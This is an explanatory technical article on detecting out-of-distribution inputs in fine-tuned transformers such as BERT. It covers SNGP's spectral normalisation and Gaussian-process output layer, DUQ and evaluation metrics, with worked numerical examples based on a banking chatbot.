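# Spectral normalisation and distance-aware output layers for detecting out-of-distribution inputs in pre-trained transformers

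## Why a fine-tuned transformer can be confident about unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs from a source or class that a model's training data did not cover. A classifier with a fixed list of classes needs such a check because it divides all its probability among those classes, even when none of them fits the input text. The usual check is the confidence of the prediction, but this is unreliable because neural networks can assign high confidence to inputs unlike anything in their training data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing the network itself. Its method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), aims to make uncertainty rise with an input's distance from the training data. Researchers dispute how well the idea carries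 over to pre-trained transformers and whether simpler remedies work as well.

For example, a bank's chatbot might sort each message into one of the requests it supports, such as reporting a lost card or checking a balance. If a customer asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets, the bot should decline or fetch a human, but it can do so only if some number computed from the message indicates that it is unfamiliar.

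### From text to class probabilities

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a sequence of vectors and repeatedly updates each vector using the others. Liu and colleagues tested SNGP for text on BERT, a typical transformer from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) pre-trained it on 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia. They trained it to predict a random 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) from the context on both sides, and to judge whether one sentence really followed another.

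BERT's tokeniser splits the chatbot's message into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 and puts a special classification marker at the front. Each token becomes a vector of 768 numbers that encodes the token and its position. Twelve layers then process the vectors. In each layer, self-attention adds to each vector a weighted mixture of information from all positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network then adds a further correction to each vector separately. Both steps have the residual form x + g(x), where g(x) is the change added to the input x, and BERT rescales the result after each addition (layer normalisation). After the last layer, the vector at the marker's position, called the pooled vector, is used as the hidden representation h of the whole text.

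Fine-tuning adds a dense head, which consists of a matrix W with one row of 768 weights for each class and usually a constant b for each class. The head computes the class scores, or logits, as z = Wh + b, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Training on labelled examples then adjusts the head and all 110 million pre-trained parameters together. Devlin and colleagues note that the pooled vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence before fine-tuning. Its geometry therefore depends a good deal on the labelled task, which here is classifying banking requests.

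### What the head's confidence measures

Suppose the bot has only two classes, "lost card" and "balance", and h has two coordinates instead of 768. Let the head's weights be (1, 0) for "lost card" and (−1, 0) for "balance", with no constants. The decision boundary, where both classes get probability 0.5, is the vertical line on which the first coordinate is zero. The training messages about lost cards cluster around (1, 0) and those about balances around (−1, 0). The medicine question lands at (3, 0).

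| Message | h | Logits: lost card, balance | Probability of "lost card" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguely worded card query | (0.5, 0) | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.731 |
| Typical lost-card message | (1, 0) | 1, −1 | 0.881 |
| Medicine question | (3, 0) | 3, −3 | 0.998 |

The unfamiliar message gets the most confident prediction of the three. With two classes, the log-odds equal the signed distance of h from the boundary multiplied by a fixed number (2 in this example), and the positions of the training examples do not enter the calculation. Moving h parallel to the boundary doesn't change the prediction either, so a message at (1, 20), far from every training example, gets the same probability of 0.881 as a typical message. This is Liu and colleagues' main criticism of the dense head.

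In networks with the ReLU activation, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, confidence can approach certainty as an input is scaled up. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and acts on each as an affine function, a matrix multiplication plus a constant. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, an input x scaled up to αx eventually enters one region and stays there as α grows. From then on, each logit changes linearly with α, so the logit with the largest slope grows relative to the others and the softmax probability of its class tends to 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have the same row of weights in that region, which is almost always true of an ordinary trained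 network. Dividing all logits by a constant temperature, a common way to reduce confidence, slows this convergence but does not prevent it.

Hein and colleagues also tested this by scaling random noise images until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 8.1 for one trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10). They proved that the opposite happens with a classifier whose logits are weighted sums of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²) centred on the training points x_l. Far from the data, every term approaches zero, so the probabilities become nearly equal.

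Hein and colleagues' theorem does not cover BERT, because attention is not piecewise affine, layer normalisation stops the hidden vectors from growing without limit, and a sentence cannot be multiplied by a number. Images have a similar restriction, since pixel values lie between 0 and 1, but the scaled noise still received over 95% confidence in at least 98.7% of cases after it was projected back into that range. For a transformer, the theorem is better treated as an analogy, though the arithmetic of the head still applies exactly to any hidden vector the network can produce.

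### Ambiguous messages, near OOD and far OOD

A low probability is not a reliable sign of unfamiliarity either. "It still hasn't arrived" may refer to a card or to a transfer, so two human labellers could reasonably disagree. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data and which more examples of the same kind will not remove. The medicine question should instead produce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more data would, in principle, reduce. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ p_k log p_k, cannot distinguish the two because it is high in both situations. They add that the division between the two types depends on the model and its inputs. If the bot could look up the customer's recent orders, the message might no longer be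 ambiguous.

Unfamiliar messages also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. The medicine question is far OOD, while a request for a banking service that this bot does not support is near OOD. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) tested this contrast in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* They fine-tuned BERT, its close relative RoBERTa and three other transformers on banking requests, using an ordinary dense head and rejecting any message whose highest probability fell below a threshold. With five training examples per request type, RoBERTa rejected 97.0% of the unrelated messages in one banking test but only 78.4% of the unsupported banking requests. In a harder test with 50 supported request types, it rejected 83.1% of the near-OOD messages but correctly handled only 43.0% of the requests it was meant to support.

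Some of the errors were made with high confidence. Zhang and colleagues masked the words that the confusable request types most often shared, expecting this to reduce the confusion. An unsupported question about when a water bill is due still got a probability of 0.84 for "bill balance", and a wish to improve a credit score got 0.86 for "credit limit change".

The far-OOD results are better than the two-class example suggests, which is a reason not to treat that example as a prediction. But they do not show that the far case is solved. Larson and colleagues (2019) built the dataset that the unrelated messages come from. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, they found that BERT did better on supported requests, but every method they tried struggled to identify unsupported ones.

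### How to score a detector

The simplest detector uses the maximum softmax probability, the probability of the predicted class, as its confidence score. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) established this baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, but warned that the probability is misleading when viewed in isolation. A detector can still be useful if it tends to rank OOD inputs as more uncertain than familiar ones, and the standard metric measures only this ranking.

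AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) interprets it as the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. For example, suppose the uncertainty score is one minus the maximum softmax probability, and three familiar messages score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40 while three OOD messages score 0.20, 0.50 and 0.70. The OOD message at 0.20 scores higher than two of the familiar ones, and the other two OOD messages score higher than all three. The OOD message therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

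The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD messages that the detector flags. When the same six messages are ranked from most to least uncertain, precision is 1, 1 and 3/4 at the three OOD messages. The average of these values, a common estimate of the area, is 0.92. If each familiar message occurs ten times, AUROC stays at 0.89 because the proportion of winning pairs has not changed. But ten false alarms now come before the last OOD message, so precision there drops to 3/13 and the average falls to 0.74. AUPR figures from test sets with different proportions of OOD inputs are therefore not comparable.

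Expected calibration error (ECE) instead measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) sorts predictions into equal-width bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If one bin holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and another holds 40 with an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

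A low ECE can be misleading. Liu and colleagues point out that a predictor can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring its input. If 30% of messages concern balances, a bot that always answers "balance" with confidence 0.30 has an ECE of zero. Good calibration on familiar data also does not guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar data. Minderer and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found recent image classifiers that were accurate and well calibrated, but Gillis and Trappenberg consider calibration on familiar data a weak predictor of behaviour once the inputs shift.

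### New classes and new styles

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes two ways a text can be OOD. In a semantic shift, the text belongs to a class that the training labels do not include, such as a request for an unsupported service. In a background shift, the text differs in topic or style from the training data, even if its class is known, as with a lost-card report in teenage slang. The medicine question shows both kinds of shift.

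Arora and colleagues divide a text's features into semantic ones, which depend on the label, and background ones, which do not. A classifier's confidence should respond only to the semantic features. By Bayes' rule, the background features contribute the same factor to every class and cancel, so even an ideal classifier would give the same probabilities if only the background changed. The second coordinate in the two-class example behaves like a background feature.

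Their experiments support the argument. They compared RoBERTa's maximum softmax probability with the text's perplexity under GPT-2, a language model they had tuned on the same training texts. Perplexity is high when the model assigns the words low probability. In detecting news stories from unseen categories, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.79 and perplexity 0.60. For a model trained on short film reviews and tested on Yelp business reviews, perplexity did better, with an AUROC of 0.99 against 0.58 for softmax confidence.

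RoBERTa classified the Yelp reviews slightly more accurately than the film reviews (94.4% against 93.8%), so its confidence was justified and the score of 0.58 is not simply a failure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) reports the same difficulty with this pair of datasets, where some detectors fell below chance, and suggests that this is probably because the longer Yelp texts contain more cues to the sentiment. An AUROC for OOD detection therefore means little unless we know what changed between the datasets, and a detector can have a low AUROC without letting through more errors.

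### Feature collapse, and three ways to respond

The medicine question has so far landed away from the training messages, but the model might instead map it to (1, 0), in the middle of the lost-card cluster. Feature collapse occurs when a model maps unfamiliar inputs to the same hidden representations as familiar ones. No output layer can then distinguish the medicine question from a lost-card message at the same point, because every score computed from h is the same for both. Fine-tuning allows this because the training loss rewards separating lost cards from balances and does not penalise discarding other information. Using a single pooled vector adds to the risk. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), that vector discards useful context that the other tokens and the intermediate layers still hold.

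Researchers draw different conclusions from this. Liu and colleagues propose SNGP, which changes both parts of the network so that the hidden layers keep dissimilar inputs apart and the output layer measures distance from the training examples.

Advocates of Bayesian neural networks and ensembles attribute this overconfidence to using a single set of weights. Many sets of weights fit the banking messages about equally well but can give different predictions for a medicine question. Averaging those predictions lowers confidence where they differ.

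The remaining view is that the network may not need to be changed. Pre-training on billions of words could already place medical and banking language far apart. A plain head would then be enough, perhaps with a score such as the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far h lies from the class averages. RoBERTa's 97.0% on unrelated messages supports this view, but its 78.4% on unsupported banking requests does not.

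## The case for measuring distance from the training data

A bot trained on labelled banking messages learns to answer banking messages, but that data doesn't determine what it should predict for a question about medicine, however many banking messages the bank collects. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue from this gap that a model needs to measure how far an input lies from its training data. The 2022 journal version makes almost the same argument.

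### The worst-case argument

The authors divide all possible inputs into a training domain, meaning the kinds of input that the training data covers, and everything outside it. Outside the domain, the true label probabilities could be anything, so the authors look for the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss. They describe this minimax problem as a game in which the model chooses its probabilities, and an opponent called nature then chooses the true ones to make the loss as large as possible. Nature's choice has to agree with the training data inside the domain but is free outside it.

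The loss must be a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The Brier score and the log loss both qualify. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each class's predicted probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Expected calibration error (ECE) does not qualify, because a model that ignores its input can also get a perfect score.

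With K classes, the solution is:

p(y | x) = p(y | x, inside) × P(inside) + (1/K) × P(outside)

Here p(y | x, inside) is the prediction the model learned from its data, and P(inside) is the probability that the input belongs to the training domain. The model should use the learned prediction for inputs inside the domain and give every class the same probability for inputs outside it.

To prove this, Liu and colleagues split the expected loss into one part for inputs inside the domain and another for inputs outside it. The two regions do not overlap, so the label distribution in one does not restrict the label distribution in the other, and the two parts can be minimised separately. Liu and colleagues take the learned prediction inside the domain as given, which leaves only the outside part. There, the worst-case labels can be chosen independently at every input, so a prediction that minimises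 the worst-case loss at each input also minimises the total. The final lemma shows that, without any information about the labels, the best prediction at a single input is the uniform one.

The two-class bot shows why the lemma holds. Suppose it gives the medicine question a probability of 0.998 for "lost card". If the correct label is "balance", the Brier score is 0.998² + 0.998² = 1.99. If the bot gives each class 0.5, the score is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 whichever label is correct. Any other prediction puts one class below 0.5 and has a larger worst-case loss, which occurs when that class is correct. The lemma also holds for any number of classes and for the Bregman scores, a broad family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score and the log loss.

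If the bot estimates a 10% chance that the medicine question is inside the domain, the formula gives "lost card" a probability of 0.1 × 0.998 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The proof doesn't quite cover this case, because it treats each input as definitely inside or outside. With a 10% chance of being inside, the worst-case outside labels still make both classes equally likely overall, and the safest prediction is then 0.5. The formula is therefore better suited to choosing between the two predictions than to blending them exactly. Liu and colleagues don't present it as a practical algorithm. They use it to show that a good predictor has to take P(inside) into account, because the best solution contains that probability.

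### Distance awareness and its two conditions

Liu and colleagues propose distance as the way to judge whether an input belongs to the domain. They call a model distance aware if some measure of its uncertainty, u(x), such as the entropy or variance of its prediction, satisfies:

u(x) = v(d(x, X_IND))

X_IND is the training domain, v is a monotonic function (here, an increasing one), and d is the average distance d_X(x, x′) between the input x and the training inputs x′. The definition relies on a "suitable" metric d_X, whose distances reflect meaningful differences. For sentences, the intended metric measures similarity of meaning rather than the number of words that differ.

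"Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness" describes distance awareness as a necessary condition for optimal uncertainty, but its formula for the optimal prediction doesn't quite establish this. The formula requires the probability that an input lies inside the training domain, and distance is only one way to estimate that probability. A language model's perplexity, for example, can indicate that a text is unusual without measuring its distance from any training example.

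Their standard example of a distance-aware model is a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, whose variance rises towards a maximum as an input moves away from the training examples. Applied directly to high-dimensional data, however, such a model tends to generalise poorly. The authors therefore place it on top of a neural network, so that the logits become g(h(x)), where h is the mapping from the input to the hidden representation and g is the output layer. The whole model is distance aware if it meets two conditions:

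- The output layer g is distance aware, so its uncertainty reflects distances between hidden representations.
- The hidden mapping h is distance preserving, so those distances correspond to meaningful distances between inputs.

The second condition has a precise form, the bi-Lipschitz condition. For some constants 0 < L₁ < L₂ and every pair of inputs:

L₁ × d_X(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ × d_X(x₁, x₂)

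If L₁ is 0.5 and L₂ is 2, two inputs 4 units apart must have hidden representations between 2 and 8 units apart. The lower bound rules out feature collapse. The upper bound stops meaningless changes, such as faint noise in a photograph, from moving the representation far. SNGP uses a GP layer to make the output distance-aware and spectral normalisation to preserve distances in the hidden representations. It is designed to preserve distances only approximately, because networks often compress their inputs into fewer dimensions, which loses some information, and because a very strict bound would limit what the network can learn.

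### The two-moons demonstration

Liu and colleagues illustrate the two conditions with a small synthetic dataset called two moons. Its training points form two crescents in a plane, one for each class, and a separate cluster of OOD points is left out of training. They trained four versions of a six-layer residual network and plotted each one's confidence across the plane.

| Version | Hidden representation | Confidence away from the training data |
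|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Maps familiar and OOD points close together | High |
| Spectral normalisation only | Better quality | Still high, because of the dense head |
| GP layer only | Maps familiar and OOD points close together | Still high in places, especially near the OOD cluster |
| Both (SNGP) | Smooth | Low |

Neither change was enough by itself, as expected from the argument. In a second experiment, with a 12-layer network and 500 training points per class, SNGP's map of uncertainty resembled that of an exact Gaussian process applied directly to the coordinates. An ensemble of ten networks was uncertain only near the decision boundary and confidently classified the OOD cluster.

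The demonstration makes the mechanism easy to see, but it is weak evidence about text. Its results are pictures rather than detection scores. It also displays the hidden representations with t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but can distort larger distances. Most importantly, ordinary distance in the plane is an obvious metric for points with two coordinates, but sentences have no such obvious metric.

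### DUQ, an earlier distance-based design

Earlier in 2020, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, had already combined a distance-based output with a constraint on the hidden layers. Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), replaces the dense head with a centroid for each class, a point around which that class's training examples should gather. The score for class c is:

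K_c = exp(−‖W_c h − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

Here, e_c is the centroid, n is its number of coordinates, W_c is a learned matrix for the class, and the length scale σ controls how quickly the score falls with distance. DUQ predicts the class with the highest score and treats the input as unfamiliar if even that score is low. Unlike softmax probabilities, the scores do not have to add up to 1, so they can all be low together.

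In the two-class example, let the centroids be (1, 0) and (−1, 0), let σ be 1, and let W_c leave h unchanged. A typical lost-card message at (1, 0) scores 1. The dense head was confident about the medicine question at (3, 0) and a message at (1, 20), but here they score exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 and practically zero.

Training pulls each example towards its own centroid and pushes it away from the others, but this does not determine where unfamiliar inputs go. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore add a gradient penalty:

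λ × [‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1]²

The gradient measures how strongly the sum of the class scores responds to a small change in the input, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is two-sided, meaning it discourages sensitivity both above and below 1. A one-sided penalty that limits only high sensitivity would still allow the network to map every input to the same point. On the two moons dataset, the one-sided penalty left patches of high confidence outside the data, much as training without a penalty did. With the two-sided penalty, DUQ had high confidence only near the training points.

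They also trained DUQ on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested whether it could detect photographs of house numbers (SVHN). Its AUROC was 0.927 with the penalty and 0.861 without, compared with 0.906 for an ordinary softmax network. The distance-based output therefore did better than the softmax output only when the penalty constrained the hidden layers, which supports the claim that both conditions matter. The penalty reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. It made little difference on a simpler pair of datasets, clothing images and handwritten digits, where the largest penalty weights slightly reduced the AUROC.

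An ensemble of five networks scored 0.933 on the photographs, slightly above DUQ, even though ensembles had failed on two moons. Van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute that failure to the simplicity of the dataset, on which all the members learn nearly the same diagonal boundary. Results on two moons therefore probably understate how well ensembles work on realistic data.

The paper describes its explanation of the gradient penalty as speculative. The penalty does not affect sensitivity in directions at right angles to the gradient, so the network could still map inputs that differ in those directions to the same representation. The bi-Lipschitz condition is a clearer target because it applies to every pair of inputs.

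DUQ was also difficult to train on problems with many classes. Its original image tests had only ten classes. In the journal version, Liu and colleagues report that its output layer is hard to optimise and scale, so they replaced it with a GP layer for CIFAR-100 (100 classes). They left DUQ out of their tests on ImageNet (1,000 classes) because they found it difficult to scale and prone to losing accuracy.

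The main cause of DUQ's training failures may be its gradient penalty rather than the number of classes. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) attributes similar failures with a larger network on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet to this penalty. DUQ did train with spectral normalisation instead and careful tuning, although less stably than its competitors. Liu and colleagues suggest that, because a residual block computes x + g(x), forcing its gradient towards 1 can push g(x) towards zero, so that the block returns its input unchanged. They did manage to train DUQ with BERT on 150 types of request. Its AUPR was better than plain BERT's (0.806 against 0.757), but its calibration error was more than twice as high (0.059 against 0.024).

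The penalty also slows training. On one graphics card, a pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 103 seconds with the penalty and 27 seconds without it. Later methods constrain the network in other ways. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) keeps DUQ's centroids but uses a network that is bi-Lipschitz by construction. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), one of the methods in the software library *probly* (2026), uses spectral normalisation and fits a Gaussian distribution to the hidden representations of each class.

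### What the argument assumes

The uniform prediction is best only if, as Liu and colleagues say in a footnote, labels outside the domain are adversarial and the classes have clearly different meanings. Their example is a cancer model for which the true answer is always a different cancer requiring a completely different treatment. Many real OOD inputs are less adversarial. A pickup truck is new to a classifier trained only on other kinds of truck, but "truck" is still a sensible guess, and Liu and colleagues accept that a non-uniform prediction can be reasonable in such cases.

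This caution can make predictions worse. The film-review classifier that Arora and colleagues tested on Yelp business reviews was right 94.4% of the time. If its confidence had matched that accuracy, its expected Brier score would have been about 0.11, compared with 0.5 for uniform predictions. For the medicine question, neither "lost card" nor "balance" is correct, so there is no true label to compare the prediction with. A uniform prediction is still useful as a signal to decline, but any other reliable warning would work as well.

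The argument also depends on a suitable metric but does not provide one. "I have lost my card" and "I have not lost my card" differ by one word but require different responses. Liu and colleagues reply that a bound on surface distances still implies a bound on differences in meaning, though a weaker one. If two sentences are ten times further apart in meaning than on the surface, for example, the lower bound L₁ becomes L₁/10. The algebra is correct, but the guarantee weakens as the mismatch grows, and they do not measure the mismatch for real text. They also point out that pre-training can teach a model which texts are similar, and the case for a plain head is based on this point.

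Even a complete description of the training data may not determine which distance metric is suitable. Van Amersfoort and colleagues imagine a classifier with two input features, both usually close to zero, where the label depends only on the sign of the first. Given the input (1, 1000), the model should flag the extreme value if the second feature is a medical measurement, but should ignore it if the feature is the temperature on a distant planet. The training labels are the same in both cases, so someone has to decide which changes matter. Forcing a network to respond to irrelevant changes can also make accurate classification harder.

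The formal definition has a more basic problem, which neither version of the paper discusses. Suppose the training data form two equal clusters on a line, at −5 and +5. A point at 0 is 5 units from both, so its average distance is 5. A point at +5 is in the middle of one cluster and 10 units from the other, so its average distance is also 5. The definition therefore requires the same uncertainty for a point in the empty gap and a point surrounded by training examples. The 2020 version averages squared distances, which gives 25 for the point at 0 and 50 for the point at +5, so it requires higher uncertainty for the point surrounded by training examples.

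A Gaussian process with a suitably short length scale has low variance at +5 and high variance at 0, so the standard example in the SNGP paper does not satisfy the paper's definition. Distance to the nearest training example would give the expected ranking, since it is 0 at +5 and 5 at 0. The flaw is in the definition rather than in SNGP's calculations, but it matters for a banking bot because different kinds of request may well form separate clusters.

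### Distance to the boundary and distance to the data

In the journal version of their paper, Liu and colleagues describe distance from the training data and distance from the decision boundary as equally important, with different purposes. If new inputs come from the same source as the training data, distance from the boundary helps to find ambiguous cases such as "It still hasn't arrived". If the inputs are likely to change and mistakes are dangerous, they recommend distance from the training data. The claim that distance awareness is necessary therefore depends on wanting protection against the worst case.

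SNGP's final probabilities depend on both the distance from the decision boundary and the distance from the training data, because the variance from the GP layer shrinks the logits. Liu and colleagues suggest that the variance alone may be the better measure for detecting OOD inputs. In the 2020 version, they drew the two-moons maps from both the variance and the probabilities, and the maps based on probabilities followed the decision boundary more closely.

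## How SNGP computes its uncertainty

For each class, an SNGP model computes a mean logit and a variance, whereas an ordinary classifier computes only a logit. The SNGP model learns to compute the mean through normal training, and it calculates the variance from a matrix that it builds during one pass through the training data. TensorFlow's tutorial *Uncertainty-aware Deep Learning with SNGP* has working code for a small network. The settings for BERT are in the appendices of the two SNGP papers.

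### Limiting the spectral norm

A weight matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions, and its spectral norm is the largest of these amounts. After each training step, SNGP estimates the spectral norm λ of each weight matrix W it controls. If λ is larger than a chosen bound c, SNGP replaces W with cW/λ.

Computing the exact spectral norm of a large matrix W at every training step would be slow, so SNGP estimates it with power iteration. It starts with a random vector v of length 1, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns v closer to the direction that W stretches most, so the length of Wv approaches the spectral norm.

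For example, let W have the rows (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 1.0), and start with v = (1, 0). Then Wv = (0.6, 0.8), and its length, 1.000, is the first estimate of W's spectral norm. Multiplying Wv by the transpose of W gives (1.0, 0.8), which rescales to (0.781, 0.625). This is the new v, and it raises the estimate to 1.334. Another round gives 1.342, which matches the exact value, √1.8, to three decimal places.

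With c = 0.95 and the estimate of 1.334, SNGP multiplies every entry of W by 0.95/1.334 = 0.712. The new rows are (0.427, 0) and (0.570, 0.712), and the true norm is now 0.955. This is slightly above the bound because power iteration underestimated the norm of W. It can never overestimate the norm, since W cannot stretch any vector by more than its spectral norm. If SNGP had stopped at the first estimate of 1.000, the rescaled matrix would have had a norm of 1.27.

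Liu and colleagues still found one round per training step sufficient. Each step starts from the previous step's v, and the weights change only a little between steps, so the estimate improves as training continues. The TensorFlow tutorial describes the norm as moving gradually towards its target. It also defines the spectral norm as the largest eigenvalue of W, which is not true in general. The eigenvalues of the example matrix are 0.6 and 1.0, so a check based on them would miss much of the stretching.

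Miyato and colleagues (2018) introduced spectral normalisation for image-generating networks in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*. Behrmann and colleagues (2019) applied it to residual networks in *Invertible Residual Networks*, and Liu and colleagues follow their recommendation.

Rescaling shrinks every direction, including those that W already compressed. In the example, the smaller singular value falls from 0.447 to 0.318. Spectral normalisation therefore limits stretching but cannot prevent collapse by itself, so SNGP relies on the residual form x + g(x) to prevent it.

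The choice of c is a compromise, because a smaller c preserves distances better but restricts what the network can learn.

### Replacing the dense head with random features

A Gaussian process starts with an assumption about how strongly the logits of two messages are related before the model has seen any labels. With an RBF kernel, the covariance between the logits at two hidden representations h and h′ is:

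k(h, h′) = σ² × exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2)

The kernel amplitude σ² sets the overall scale of the covariance. If σ² = 1, the covariance is 1 for identical representations, 0.61 at a distance of 1, and 0.01 at a distance of 3. The model therefore learns a lot from a label about nearby messages and almost nothing about distant ones.

Exact calculation with this model requires inverting a matrix that holds the covariance of every pair of training messages. The work grows with the cube of the number of messages. For 20,000 messages, the matrix has 400 million entries and inverting it takes on the order of 8 trillion operations. The hidden representations also change throughout training, so the matrix would soon be out of date.

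Classification adds another difficulty. Class labels do not follow a Gaussian distribution, so the updated distribution over the logits has no exact formula. Researchers usually approximate it with variational inference or Markov chain Monte Carlo, but Liu and colleagues avoid both because they complicate a production system. They wanted a simple way to make the output layer distance aware, rather than the most accurate approximation to a Gaussian process.

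Their solution uses random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht (2008) introduced in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*. The layer converts h into a vector of D cosines:

φ(h) = √(2σ²/D) × cos(Rh + b)

R is a matrix of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and b holds random offsets between 0 and 2π. The layer draws both once and never changes them. D, the number of features, defaults to 1,024 in the TensorFlow code.

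The inner product φ(h)·φ(h′) approximates the kernel. To see why, let r be one row of R and b its offset. A standard trigonometric identity gives:

2 cos(r·h + b) cos(r·h′ + b) = cos(r·(h − h′)) + cos(r·(h + h′) + 2b)

The last term averages to zero over the random offsets. The remaining term depends only on the difference between h and h′, and its average over normally distributed r is exactly exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). With a finite number of features, the result only approximates this average. For σ² = 1 and 1,024 features, the typical error is between 0.02 and 0.03, and halving it takes four times as many features.

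This error matters most at long distances, where the true similarity is almost zero but the approximation fluctuates around zero. Liu and colleagues compared the approximation with an exact Gaussian process on a one-dimensional regression problem with two groups of training points. Away from the data, the mean returned towards zero and the variance rose in both models, but the random-feature approximation also had small periodic ripples. A variational approximation did worse in one respect, since its mean did not return to zero between or beyond the groups.

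The logit for class k is φ(h)·β_k, where β_k is a vector of D trainable weights. The output layer is therefore a small two-layer network whose first layer is fixed. Its second layer trains together with the hidden layers by gradient descent, as a dense head would, so the hidden layers can adapt to the fixed kernel. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why performance depended little on the number of features or on the kernel's length scale, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

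### The Laplace approximation

Training finds a single best set of output weights, which gives the mean logits. The variance depends on how far those weights could move without fitting the training data much worse. The Laplace approximation describes this range with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, and the curvature of the loss at that point determines its spread. If the loss rises steeply when the weights change in some direction, the data constrain the weights tightly in that direction, and the variance there is small.

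For two classes, the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, called the precision matrix, is:

Σ⁻¹ = sI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

The sum on the right runs over the training examples. For the i-th example, φᵢ is the vector of random features and pᵢ is the predicted probability. The number s, which Liu and colleagues call the ridge factor, is the precision before any training data is included, and I is the identity matrix.

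The main SNGP formulas use τ in place of s, but not consistently. τ is a variance in the prior for the weights and in the training loss, where a larger value allows larger weights, but it is a precision (the inverse of a variance) in the precision matrix, where a larger value restricts them. The formulas agree only when τ = 1. Using s as the prior precision throughout makes them consistent. The prior variance of each weight is then 1/s, and the penalty in the training loss is (s/2)‖β‖².

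Each training example adds precision in the direction of its own features, so messages with similar features get a lower variance. Its contribution is weighted by p(1 − p), the curvature of the log loss. This weight is 0.25 for an example at the decision boundary, where p = 0.5, but only 0.0099 when p = 0.99, because a small change to a large logit barely affects the loss.

A confidently classified message therefore provides little information about the exact value of the logit. About 100 lost-card messages at the same point, each with a probability of 0.99, contribute as much precision as one example with a weight of 1. If their probabilities rise to 0.999, their combined weight falls to 0.1. With a ridge of s = 0.1, the variance at that point would then be half its value far from the data. A smaller ridge largely avoids this, since s = 0.001 reduces the variance there to 1% of its value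 far from the data. Liu and colleagues describe the ridge as a way to keep the matrix inversion stable when there are few examples.

SNGP needs to build the precision matrix only in the final epoch, the last pass through the training data. Strictly, the hidden layers should stay fixed during this pass, because otherwise the model represents the first examples slightly differently from the last. Liu and colleagues found that letting the layers keep training made no significant difference, probably because the representation had already settled. The TensorFlow code instead builds the matrix in every epoch and resets it at the start of the next. Without the reset, 100 epochs would count every example 100 times and make the variance far too small.

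For larger tasks, Liu and colleagues use a moving average instead. After each batch of examples, they multiply the old precision matrix by m = 0.999 and add 0.001 times the batch's contribution. The matrix therefore approaches the contribution of one batch rather than the sum over the whole dataset, which is 500 times larger with batches of 32 from 16,000 messages. The initial ridge also shrinks, with 61% of it left after 500 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. These effects help explain why, as Liu and colleagues report, the best kernel amplitude depends on which method builds the matrix.

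With more than two classes, the full precision matrix must also cover every pair of classes. For 150 request types and 2,048 features, it would have 307,200 rows. A separate matrix for each class would still take about 630 million entries in total. For problems with many classes, Liu and colleagues therefore share one matrix, 2,048 × 2,048 or smaller, across all classes and replace p in the weight with the highest class probability.

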